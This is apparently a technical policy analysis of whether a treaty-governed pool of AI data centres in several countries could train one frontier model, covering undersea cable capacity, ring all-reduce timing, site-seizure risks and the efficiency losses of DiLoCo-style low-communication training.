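Colossus 2 has the most computing power, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million, but the lower figure fits better with the comparison that puts Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2, because Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). With 1.1 million, Colossus 2 would hold about 12% of the example pool instead of 16%, and would need around 830 days to repeat the pool's run.

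Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. The difference comes from chips that do more work per watt. If both trends continue, a cap written in megawatts would let a site's computing power grow by about 40% a year.

Developers plan much larger campuses. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is expected to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Most of the biggest projects are in the United States, but in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates would have two million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. A regime that began then would have to decide whether to break up existing campuses or let them exceed the cap.

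The regime would also have to decide where one site ends and the next begins. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI's database counts buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator and are less than 10 kilometres apart. The buildings don't have to be connected, which suits a rule meant to guard against seizure.

### Why developers prefer one campus

If fast links are essential only within a few racks, developers could in principle build many small sites. They prefer large ones partly because adding copies of a model on the same campus slows each chip very little. When Fan and colleagues tripled the number of chips from 4,096 to 12,288 and enlarged the batch to match, each chip lost about 2% of its speed.

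Reliability is another reason. In synchronous training, one late chip can hold up all the others. In Nvidia's tests of another sharding method on 512 chips, delays in collecting weights during the backward pass varied from 0.39 to 0.93 seconds per step. Nearly all the difference came from waiting for the last chip in each group. Long-distance links add more equipment that can fail or slow down, and a broken cable between cities takes longer to repair than one inside a data center.

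A single campus is also easier to manage. When a chip fails, the scheduling software can replace it with almost any spare on the same network, while a spare in another city may have too slow a connection for the job. One team of technicians can maintain all the equipment from one stock of parts. In a pooled regime, every additional site would also need inspectors and guards.

Finally, a campus leaves engineers free to adopt methods that communicate more. Nvidia's experiments contain two examples:

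- Muon, a newer optimiser, calculates each update from a whole matrix of weights, which has to be reassembled or processed jointly if several chips share it.
- Training on very long texts requires chips to exchange data about different parts of the same text. With sequences of a million tokens, each text was spread over 128 chips in two racks, and almost none of the time spent on these exchanges overlapped with calculation.

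Both of these would still work at a site with a few dozen racks. The argument for a huge campus is stronger for methods not yet invented, which might need frequent exchanges among tens of thousands of chips. A developer with one campus could try such a method immediately. A regime whose sites depend on a fixed amount of fibre might have to do without it, while a host that seized a site could use it there.

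### Power and permits push the other way

Finding enough electricity in one place is the main obstacle to larger campuses. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* forecasts 9 gigawatts for the leading machine, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial facility uses. Both forecasts assume that recent growth continues, which a treaty might prevent.

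In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 a single American campus could reach 1 to 5 gigawatts, while a network of sites could draw on 2 to 45 gigawatts. Current plans for 2028 fall within the single-campus range. If training runs keep growing as forecast, many would need more than one campus.

Permits can also affect where equipment goes. The company behind Colossus 2 installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get them approved sooner.

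A single cluster often fills several buildings. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes one with 83,000 chips and 150 megawatts in five 30-megawatt buildings. Companies have also begun to link separate sites. Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta through a dedicated fibre network. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, infrastructure manager Alistair Speirs describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Linking the sites also means Microsoft does not have to depend on the electricity available in one part of the country, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*.

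Companies still seem to treat splitting a run as a second choice. In its 2025 study of decentralised training, Epoch AI expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they split runs across long distances. A company can choose based on the price of power and fibre. A regime with a strict per-site cap would have to split its largest runs even where one campus could get enough electricity, and some of the links would cross national borders.

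## Can sites in different countries train one model while synchronising at every step?

Sites on one landmass probably can, because fibre on land is cheap compared with the chips it connects. Sites on different continents would need many new undersea cables, a slower run or a smaller model. Developers have published measurements only for distances up to about 1,000 kilometres, so conclusions about longer distances are based on calculation.

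### How long a training step lasts

The 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example pool use synchronous data parallelism, exchanging gradients at every step. Each site processes a share of each batch proportional to its computing power. The model has 72 trillion weights, compared with 2 trillion in Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. It uses 4 trillion of its weights for any one token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

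Developers can use larger batches to lengthen each step, so that the exchange takes up a smaller share of the time, but only up to a point. The gradient from a batch estimates the best direction to change the weights in, and more text makes the estimate more accurate. Beyond the critical batch size, extra text improves the estimate so little that most of the computation spent on it is wasted.

Epoch AI relies on work from 2025 by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. Extrapolating to 2,000 trillion tokens gives a batch of 1.1 billion:

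- 2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch = 1.8 million steps
- 100 days / 1.8 million steps = 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI then limits each exchange to about 5% of a step, or 250 milliseconds. The run would take at most 105 days, even if the chips do nothing else during each exchange.

The batch size assumed here is a long extrapolation. It is about 17 times the largest used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, which was 63 million tokens. If batches larger than DeepSeek-V3's did not work, the run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and the same exchanges between sites would make it about 80% longer.

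### How the sites combine their gradients

If every site sent its gradients to a central one, that site would receive 22 full sets at each step. Epoch AI uses a method called ring all-reduce instead, in which the sites form a loop and each exchanges data only with its two neighbours:

1. Each site divides its gradients into 23 pieces, and each piece has a different site that will add up the total.
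2. Partial sums for a piece travel towards that site from both sides. Every site on the way adds its own values.
3. The site combines the two sums and sends the total back out in both directions.

All the pieces move at once, so no link sits idle. Each link carries about one full set of gradients in each direction, however many sites there are, and the signal delay adds up to one trip around the loop:

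exchange time = loop length × 5 microseconds per km + size of gradients / link capacity

A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the 4,800-kilometre loop. At 16 bits per weight, the gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million billion bits), which links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) transfer in about 190 milliseconds. The total is just under 220 milliseconds, and the switches add less than a millisecond.

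Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic. Carrying that much data on land takes about 120 pairs of fibres. Burying a cable costs around $53,000 per kilometre, while the fibre and its casing add only $6,700, so a builder could double the capacity of the route for about 11% more. The whole network would cost about $410 million, including $120 million for switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

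Companies are building larger links than these, and Meta's connections between regions have at least twice the capacity. Epoch AI expects getting permits to be harder than the engineering, since even a route across several American states needs many of them. A treaty could settle the permits for an international route in advance.

### Moving the network across an ocean

The rough calculation below keeps Epoch AI's model, step time and 250-millisecond limit but lengthens the loop to 25,000 kilometres. That is enough to cross the Atlantic twice, with more than 10,000 kilometres left for routes on land.

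The signal delay is now 125 milliseconds, half of the time allowed. The links have to move 1.15 petabits in the other half, which takes about 9.2 Pbps, or 46 cables like MAREA. (An ordinary ring all-reduce, which Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, sends data around the loop twice. The delay would then use up all 250 milliseconds.)

Newer cables carry more data. Meta's Anjana runs 7,121 kilometres from South Carolina to Spain and has 24 fibre pairs of 20 terabits per second each, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta's Anjana subsea cable lands in Santander, Spain*. *Anjana Is Ready* (2025) reports that the cable was ready for use by October 2025 at the full 480 terabits per second. Each ocean crossing would need 20 such cables, so the ring would need 40 because it has to cross out and back.

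The sites could not lease this much capacity. The world's international internet bandwidth totalled 1,835 terabits per second in September 2025, a fifth of what one link in this ring would carry. *Building Tomorrow's Internet* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that operators have already used more than half of the potential capacity on major routes.

New cables are expensive, but much less so than the chips. Qiu (2026), in *MDM Unveils $500M NARW 1 & NARW 2 Transatlantic Subsea Cable Systems*, reports that an Irish developer plans to build two cables for about $250 million each. At that price, 40 cables would cost $10 billion, around 4% of the $240 billion for data centres and racks. Cables across the Pacific are longer and would cost more.

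The bigger obstacle is the industry's capacity to build the cables. TeleGeography's *What to Know About Transport Networks in 2026* forecast that nearly 40 new undersea cables would enter service worldwide that year, up from about 15 in 2025, and that their total value would be the highest in at least a decade. The ring would need a similar number on top of these, all long and with the highest capacity available.

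Future cables may have more capacity, so each crossing would need fewer of them. TechRadar's *Europe races Meta and Japan to launch first Petabit-class submarine cable* describes plans for a petabit-class system between five countries in northern Europe before 2030, but it would be only about 1,600 kilometres long. In *The Case for a DNANF 1Pb/s Trans-Atlantic Submarine Cable* (2025), Poggiolini and Poletti make a speculative case for 1 Pbps in each direction across the Atlantic through hollow fibres, in which light travels about 50% faster than in glass. With hollow fibre all the way around, the delay would fall to about 83 milliseconds and seven such cables per crossing would be enough.

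### Accepting a slower run

The 5% limit was Epoch AI's choice, and relaxing it saves a lot of cable. If the chips still wait during the whole exchange, the 25,000-kilometre ring performs as follows:

| Capacity of each link | Exchange time | Splitting efficiency | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Anjanas (9.6 Pbps) | 0.25 seconds | 0.95 | 105 days |
| 5 Anjanas (2.4 Pbps) | 0.6 seconds | 0.89 | 113 days |
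| 2 Anjanas (0.96 Pbps) | 1.3 seconds | 0.78 | 128 days |
| 1 Anjana (0.48 Pbps) | 2.5 seconds | 0.66 | 153 days |
| 1 MAREA (0.2 Pbps) | 5.9 seconds | 0.45 | 223 days |

Using five cables per crossing instead of twenty delays the project by only about a week. A seized site's catch-up time is the same in every row of the table, but the project's lead shrinks because its own model arrives later.

The extra cables would still be worth buying for a project that planned many such runs. Another 15 cables on each of the two crossings cost $7.5 billion, while the drop in efficiency from 0.95 to 0.89 leaves 6% of the $240 billion of equipment idle, or about $15 billion worth.

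Engineers can also overlap part of the exchange with other work, as they do on a single campus. If they could overlap one second of it, the ring would meet the original 105-day target with links of about 1 Pbps, or three cables like Anjana per crossing. How much they could overlap depends on how each site divides its share of the batch, because most gradients are final only after the site has processed the last portion.

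A smaller pool also needs less network capacity. With half the chips and a 200-day run, the 5% allowance doubles to 500 milliseconds. The delay stays at 125 milliseconds, so the required capacity falls by two thirds, to about 3 Pbps.

The size of the sanctioned run matters even more. At Epoch AI's ratios between weights, tokens and computation, a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would train a model with about 10 trillion weights on roughly 280 trillion tokens. Under the square-root rule for batch size, the run would take 680,000 steps, each lasting 12.6 seconds if the run took 100 days. The links would need only about 320 terabits per second to stay within 5%, so one cable like Anjana would be enough for each crossing.

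This works because the run uses only 200 megawatts of chips and so proceeds slowly. If the whole 10-gigawatt pool were used to finish it in two days, each step would last a quarter of a second, and the delay around the loop would make it 50% longer, even before counting the time to transfer data. A pool spread over several continents is poor at finishing a moderate-sized run quickly, while one large campus could do it. This could matter in an emergency, for instance if the project had to respond to a host that had seized a site.

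### Hosts on one landmass or several

Undersea cables carry less than land routes mainly because they contain fewer fibres. Their amplifiers draw electricity through the cable from the shore, which limits how many fibre pairs they can serve. Anjana has 24 pairs, while Epoch AI's land route has 120, and each pair on the land route has about two and a half times the capacity of one of Anjana's.

On land, distance is a smaller problem. With Epoch AI's 6 Pbps links, the loop could grow from 4,800 to about 11,600 kilometres before the exchange took more than 250 milliseconds. A loop of that length could connect hosts across much of Europe and western Asia. The fibre would cost about $700 million at American prices, and mountains, deserts and short sea crossings would add to the cost.

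But the two countries with the most chips, the United States and China, are on different landmasses. A regime with sites in both would have to link them across an ocean. A regime confined to one landmass would have to persuade one of the two countries to host no sites, which may be hard to negotiate because that country would depend on its rival's neighbours for access to the pool.

One ocean crossing can be enough if the sites form a chain instead of a ring. Partial sums flow from both ends towards the middle, and the totals flow back out. Each link carries as much data as in the ring, as long as the pieces move in a steady stream. A 12,000-kilometre chain that includes a transatlantic cable route has a delay of 60 milliseconds and needs about 6 Pbps. That would take 13 cables with the capacity of Anjana, at around $3.3 billion, instead of 40. The return crossing in a ring would then serve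 mostly as a backup in case a link breaks.

If the links to a distant site have too little capacity, the project would train faster without it. Suppose one 800-megawatt site, with 8% of the pool's computing power, is overseas and the rest are close together. Leaving it out removes that 8%, and the remaining sites train at about 0.87 of the speed of the whole pool on one campus. In the 25,000-kilometre example, including the site gives 0.89 with the capacity of five Anjana cables per crossing, but less than 0.87 with four.

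### What developers have done

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra synchronously across multiple data centres, using data parallelism between large groups of chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with several groups of 8,960 chips each. Neither report gives the distances between the data centres.

Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 run used two to four buildings close together, drawing between 20 and 200 megawatts. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes a cluster of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 24 kilometres from each other and another about 80 kilometres away. Even if Google used all of these sites for the run, they were in one country and close enough for the signal delay to be negligible.

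Meta has trained at larger scale, but not over longer distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 trained on 16,000 chips in one building, while Llama 4 used more than 100,000 in several. Llama 4's training used data parallelism between buildings, and only 11.3% of all traffic passed between them.

Meta's newer Muse Wonder model trained on the first phase of Prometheus, a cluster in Ohio that now has hundreds of thousands of chips in connected buildings. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that useful work took up more than 85% of the pretraining time. That figure reflects failures of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the time lost to the links between buildings.

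The main long-distance measurement comes from NVIDIA, which trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, first in one data centre and then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. At each step of the split run, the chips in each data centre combined their gradients, and the two sites then exchanged the results in small chunks while other calculations continued. The split run kept over 96% of the single-site speed.

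This supports Epoch AI's 5% allowance, but at a much smaller scale. The example pool has about 1,200 times as many chips, and its model has over 200 times as many weights. NVIDIA also measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds. At the usual speed in fibre, that corresponds to a route of about 2,100 kilometres, twice the distance between the sites. Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so planners should not estimate the delay from the distance on a map.

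Microsoft is building for this kind of distance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and it has deployed 120,000 miles (193,000 kilometres) of dedicated fibre for the network connecting such sites. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 769,000 H100-equivalents. When Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

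Microsoft's announcement describes what the network is meant to do but reports no completed run across the two sites. Microsoft also uses the network to assign different jobs to different sites, which doesn't require the sites to synchronise. The analyst Dylan Patel is more confident. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he cites Microsoft's fibre deals, worth more than $10 billion, as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across data centres.

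Smaller companies can now buy a similar service. In *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, Lagonsin (2026) reports on a product that joins two American data centres into one cluster.

| Project | Distance | Chips | Loss from splitting | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Ultra and 2.5 | Undisclosed, probably short | Several groups of 8,960 for Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed | Completed runs |
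| Meta, Llama 4 | Around 10 km | Over 100,000 | Undisclosed | Completed run |
| Meta, Muse Wonder | Buildings at one location | Part of a cluster of hundreds of thousands | Not measured separately | Completed run |
| NVIDIA, 340 billion weights | About 1,000 km | 3,072 | Under 4% | Completed test |
| WhiteFibre | 83 km | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Service on sale |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | Roughly 1,000 km | Hundreds of thousands | None reported | Network built, no run reported |

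### Lost data and broken hardware

Long links may slow training more than these calculations suggest, because they lose more data. Epoch AI expects that about one packet per exchange will need resending. But Li and colleagues found that packet loss is more than 20 times as common between Meta's regions as within a building.

One simulation of a job on 100,000 chips raised the delay on each link from 0.05 to 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 kilometres of fibre. With data parallelism between buildings, each step took 7% longer when the network lost no packets and 30% longer when it lost 0.02% of them. With pipeline parallelism, the increases were 10% and 93%.

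Some of this is avoidable. The simulated network used a basic protocol that resends everything after a missing packet, while Epoch AI assumes one that resends only the missing packet. Li and colleagues suggest sending redundant data in advance so the receiver can reconstruct what is missing. NVIDIA's result also shows real losses can be small at 1,000 kilometres. But a cable like Anjana has a one-way delay of about 36 milliseconds, far beyond what the simulation covered.

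Li and colleagues also found that data parallelism may be the wrong choice between sites for some models. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gradients grow with the number of experts, but the activations that pipeline stages exchange do not. On a test network with very limited capacity between two clusters, a model with 128 experts trained 49% faster when the pipeline stages were split between the clusters. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-weight model is also a mixture of experts, so a pipeline across the ocean might need less cable. It would be more sensitive to lost packets, and each side would hold only part of the model.

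Hardware failures are a problem at this scale even on a single campus. Muse Wonder's training had an interruption about every 47,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a run on the 3.7 million chips in Epoch AI's pool would have one every 46 seconds, or about every ten steps, so engineers would have to keep the other chips training when some fail. Splitting the pool adds fibre faults, and a ship may need weeks to reach and repair a broken undersea cable.

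### Who can cut the links

A host can disconnect the site on its own territory, but many other governments could also interrupt the run. A cable from the Gulf to Europe has to pass through several countries or the Red Sea. Any state along the route could cut the cable or refuse permission to repair it, even if that state hosts no chips. A host might also press a weaker neighbour to do either.

Armed conflict is another risk. In March 2026, the trade publication Capacity described the war between Iran and the United States as the most serious threat to the undersea cable network in decades.

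Countries where cables come ashore also have legal control over them. In June 2026, Capacity reported that the American telecoms regulator had proposed new licensing requirements for undersea cables and a ban on equipment from foreign adversaries. A cable between the United States and China would need approval from both governments, and each might object to the other's hardware.

Partial damage to a high-capacity link slows training only slightly. If half of the 20 Anjanas on one crossing failed, the exchange would take about 0.37 seconds instead of 0.25, and efficiency would fall from 0.95 to 0.93. A ring can also lose one whole crossing and continue as a chain. If both crossings fail, the pool splits into two halves that can't train synchronously with each other. A regime could reduce this risk by laying cables along separate routes and making the transit states parties to the treaty, although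 each additional party could later withdraw.

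## How much is lost when sites exchange updates only occasionally?

With low-communication training, a pool that spans an ocean could train one model using a small part of the capacity of a single undersea cable. The sites train separately for many steps and then combine their updates. They spend very little time waiting, but each operation may improve the model slightly less. In published tests, this loss per operation is close to zero for two sites, small for four and noticeable for eight. No published test comes near the size of a frontier run.

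It helps to break the splitting efficiency into three parts:

splitting efficiency = share of time spent computing × learning per FLOP × engineering

The first part falls when chips wait for data from other sites. The second is how much each FLOP improves the model relative to training on one campus. The third covers bugs, restarts and the work of finding new settings for an unfamiliar method.

### How DiLoCo works

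The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google researchers published in 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the procedure for several full copies of the model, called replicas. In the simplest case each site trains one replica:

1. All sites start from the same weights.
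2. Each site trains for a fixed number of steps on its own data, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW. It sends nothing to the other sites during this time.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is its update.
4. The sites average their updates.
5. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, applies the average to the starting weights. Every site copies the result and begins again.

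Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, and the average is 0.08. Subtracting this would give 0.92, which is just the average of the two new weights. The outer optimiser also takes account of earlier rounds:

momentum = 0.9 × previous momentum + average update

new weight = starting weight − outer learning rate × (average update + 0.9 × momentum)

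If successive rounds push a weight in the same direction, the momentum builds and the weight moves further. The outer learning rate, typically between 0.4 and 1, scales the whole movement.

If sites exchange updates every 50 steps, they send one set of updates for every 50 sets of gradients that synchronous training would send. But between exchanges, each site's copy of the model learns from different text, so the copies diverge, and averaging their weights does not produce the model that synchronous training would have produced.

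### What Streaming and Decoupled DiLoCo add

The original DiLoCo sends the whole update at once while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- The sites divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchange the fragments at different times, which spreads the traffic out.
- Each site keeps training while a fragment is in transit, then merges the result into its weights.
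- The sites send each value in the update with 4 bits instead of 16 or 32.

A test of Streaming DiLoCo used a model with one billion weights, two replicas and 100 steps between exchanges. After 250 billion tokens, the model reached a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.45, the same as with ordinary data parallelism. Streaming DiLoCo had exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 terabytes for data parallelism.

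The changes depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without the fragments on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and training broke down after 500 to 900 steps.

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the sites in step, so a slow one delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a Google method that removes this constraint. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors. The program waits briefly for late sites, combines what has arrived and sends the result back. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since the last exchange. Training can continue if a site is missing.

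The team trained a model with 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips in four regions of the United States. Each step took about as long as with all eight groups in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower, but the team had reserved no extra network capacity and called the comparison "somewhat contrived". This test measured speed, and the team tested model quality on other, smaller models.

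### The ocean crossing with fewer exchanges

Synchronous training on the 25,000-kilometre ring, which crosses the Atlantic twice, needed 40 cables like Anjana to keep its delays within 5%. The following calculation keeps the same model and step time but lets the sites exchange 4-bit updates every 50 steps over one 200-terabit cable per crossing:

- 72 trillion weights × 4 bits = 288 terabits
- 288 terabits / 200 terabits per second = 1.4 seconds
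- 50 steps × 4.8 seconds = 240 seconds of training between exchanges

The signal delay adds an eighth of a second. Even if the chips do nothing during the exchange, they lose less than 1% of their time. With synchronous training over the same cables, they would be idle more than half the time.

The 4-bit figure may be slightly optimistic for a ring. Douillard and colleagues compress each site's own update but sum the updates at full precision, and a ring passes partial sums from site to site. If those sums need 16 bits, an exchange takes 5.9 seconds, or about 2.5% of the training time.

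If the sites send their updates continuously in fragments, as in Streaming DiLoCo, traffic averages 1.2 terabits per second. One of the Anjana cable's 24 fibre pairs can carry 20 terabits per second. A regime could therefore lease capacity instead of building cables, and reroute traffic if one cable failed.

The project has enough spare capacity to choose the number of steps between exchanges to suit the model. On the 200-terabit cables, exchanging every 10 steps would take up about 3% of the training time.

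Low-communication training also makes the example less dependent on very large batches. If each of the 23 sites trains its own replica, the sites split the batch of 1.1 billion tokens into shares averaging 48 million, less than DeepSeek-V3's largest batch. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger total batches than data parallelism, and that the best total batch size grows with the number of replicas.

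### How much learning is lost

The most systematic evidence comes from Charles and colleagues, who trained models of nine sizes with data parallelism and with DiLoCo. Each model saw about 20 tokens per weight, and the replicas exchanged updates every 30 steps. For models up to 2.4 billion weights, the researchers searched for the best settings for each method. For the two largest, they used settings predicted from the smaller ones. The table shows how DiLoCo's final loss compared with that of data parallelism:

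| Weights in model | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | No test |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | No test |

These small percentage differences in loss correspond to much larger differences in compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the study's formula for data parallelism, loss is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.0953. The amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grows with the square of the number of weights. Lowering loss by 1% therefore takes about 23% more compute. By this conversion, four replicas at 10 billion weights need about 6% more compute than data parallelism to reach the same loss, and eight replicas at 2.4 billion weights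 need about 25% more.

A single campus can also use the outer optimiser, which usually helped in this study. Compared with a single replica trained with that optimiser, four replicas need about 11% more compute for a model with 10 billion weights, and eight need about 36% more for one with 2.4 billion.

The gap shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion weights, which is encouraging for a regime meant to train models thousands of times larger. The last two rows of the table are less encouraging, because with four replicas the gap was no smaller at 10 billion weights than at 2.4 billion.

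The study's separately fitted formulas for data parallelism and four replicas cross at about 4 billion weights, so four replicas should have had the lower loss at 10 billion, but their loss was still higher. The formula for data parallelism also predicted a loss of 2.02 at that size, and the measured loss was 2.09. This error of about 3% is ten times larger than the gap between the two methods, so the formulas can't show whether splitting a frontier run would reduce its efficiency by 5%, by 50% or not at all.

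My conversion from loss to compute has a similar weakness. The simple formula lets loss fall towards zero, although some of a text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. If loss has a floor above zero, improvement gets harder as larger models approach it, so the same gap in loss would take more compute to close.

Loss also rises when sites wait longer between exchanges. Charles and colleagues tried intervals from 1 to 300 steps and found that the rise was less steep for larger models. The exception was exchanging at every step, which gave the worst results because the outer optimiser doesn't work well on such short intervals. In tests of Streaming DiLoCo with one billion weights and two replicas, the loss was 2.48 with exchanges every 30 steps and 2.50 with one every 100. The ocean example's interval of 50 steps lies between these.

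More training text may narrow the gap with data parallelism. In tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, a model with two billion weights, trained using eight replicas, scored slightly below one trained with data parallelism on text and image benchmarks after 26 billion tokens. After 1.3 trillion tokens it scored slightly higher, 64.9 against 64.5 on text and 52.1 against 50.6 on images. Differences this small could be partly chance.

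### More sites, each of them smaller

A strict per-site cap means more sites, and more replicas of the model if each site trains its own. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses data from Charles and colleagues to estimate that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute, so the run needs 1.5 times as much. Assuming that every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much as a single replica.

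The next table applies this rule to a run that would take 100 days if the whole pool were on one campus. The sites are equal, they lose no time waiting, and the project extends the run to make up for the lost learning.

| Sites | Compute needed | Length of sanctioned run | Catch-up time of one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.14× | 114 days | 200 days |
| 4 | 1.31× | 131 days | 400 days |
| 8 | 1.5× | 150 days | 800 days |
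| 23 | 1.84× | 184 days | 2,300 days |
| 100 | 2.45× | 245 days | 10,000 days |

Doubling the number of sites doubles the catch-up time but makes the sanctioned run only 14% longer. If the rule is roughly right, using smaller sites loses only a modest amount of learning. But at 100 sites the run lasts eight months, close to Epoch AI's 8.6-month limit on useful run length.

Epoch AI's rule rests on tests with at most eight replicas, and other experiments suggest that each further doubling requires a larger increase in compute. *LACCO* (2026), which proposes another way to overlap training and communication, includes tests of ordinary DiLoCo on a model with 134 million weights. Loss rose by 0.7% from two replicas to four, 2.3% from four to eight and 3.8% from eight to sixteen. By the conversion used above, going from two replicas to sixteen would take about four times the compute, compared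 with 1.5 times under the rule. This probably overstates the extra compute needed for a large, well-tuned run, because the model was very small and the researchers did not retune the settings for each number of replicas.

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that many replicas are difficult to combine partly because updates from different sites point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when the sites average them. The average of 16 such updates is only about a quarter as long as each one. The team therefore averages the directions and the lengths separately, which keeps the combined update at full length. With 16 replicas of a model with two billion weights, this raised the average text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6. Eight replicas still scored higher on images, at 37.6.

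*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) uses a different technique, taken from research on merging separately trained models. Its variant, IsoLoCo, loses less than DiLoCo as the number of replicas grows, but the test model had only 178 million weights.

A regime can also avoid much of the problem by letting several sites share a replica. Sites on one landmass can afford the fibre to train synchronously as one large site, so they need DiLoCo only across the ocean. In the 10-gigawatt pool, for example, 12 sites in North America could train one replica and 11 in Europe another. Each group would lose about 5% of its time to synchronous exchanges and less than 1% to the exchange between continents. Published tests suggest that using only two replicas causes little or no loss of learning.

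The catch-up time would still depend on the size of each of the 23 sites, so grouping them this way keeps the sites small while needing few replicas. It requires dedicated fibre within each landmass, which costs little compared with the chips.

### How few bits are enough?

The ocean calculation assumes 4 bits per value. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality at that precision in models with up to a few billion weights. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested lower precision on a model with two billion weights, while also simulating frequent hardware failures:

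| Bits per value | Change in loss compared with 16 bits |
|---|---|
| 4 | +0.09% |
| 2 | +32% |
| 1 | +83% |

With 2 bits or fewer, the model was practically useless.

In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated four sites sending updates to a hub over long fibre links, including the rounding and transmission errors. For a toy network with 22,000 weights, sending 5 bits per value raised the final loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%. On a simulated link of 1,000 kilometres, using 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of values each wavelength of light could carry.

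A language model with 70 million weights tolerated even 1 bit per value, but only early in training and in a single run. Reddy concludes that the requirement is between 1 and 5 bits, and that nobody has yet measured how many bits a language model needs late in training.

His simulations also show how small errors can build up. With 4 bits, the toy network's loss was 1.8% too high after 40 exchanges and 86% too high after 640. The sites applied a rounded update while the hub applied the exact one, so their copies of the model slowly diverged. When the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites, the excess loss disappeared. The run in the ocean example has 1.8 million steps and 36,000 exchanges, so a flaw like this could pass a short test and still ruin the run much later.

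Errors in some bits also do far more harm than errors in others. In Reddy's format, each block of 32 values shares a number that sets their scale, stored in what are called here scale bits. Random errors in 1 in 100 ordinary bits did no measurable harm to the language model, while errors in 1 in a million scale bits made training fail. Engineers would have to protect the scale bits with error checks, which adds little traffic.

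Sites can send much less than 4 bits per weight by leaving out most of the values. The method behind Covenant-72B, a model trained over the internet, sends only the 64 largest values in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each site stores what it left out and adds it to later updates, so the information arrives late but isn't lost.

A treaty project has little reason to go as low as 4 bits. Using 5 bits reduces the risk and lengthens the exchange in the ocean example only from 1.4 seconds to 1.8.

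### A case where quality collapsed

A model can have a reasonable loss after pretraining and still do badly after later training. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nanochat, a small open-source project that covers every stage of building a chatbot. A model with 550 million weights was trained on eight chips, each holding one replica, and the replicas exchanged updates every 100 steps during pretraining.

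After pretraining, the DiLoCo model scored 0.179 on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 0.207 for a model trained the ordinary way. The gap became much wider after both models trained on conversations and example answers. The ordinary model then scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and the DiLoCo model scored 25%, the same as guessing.

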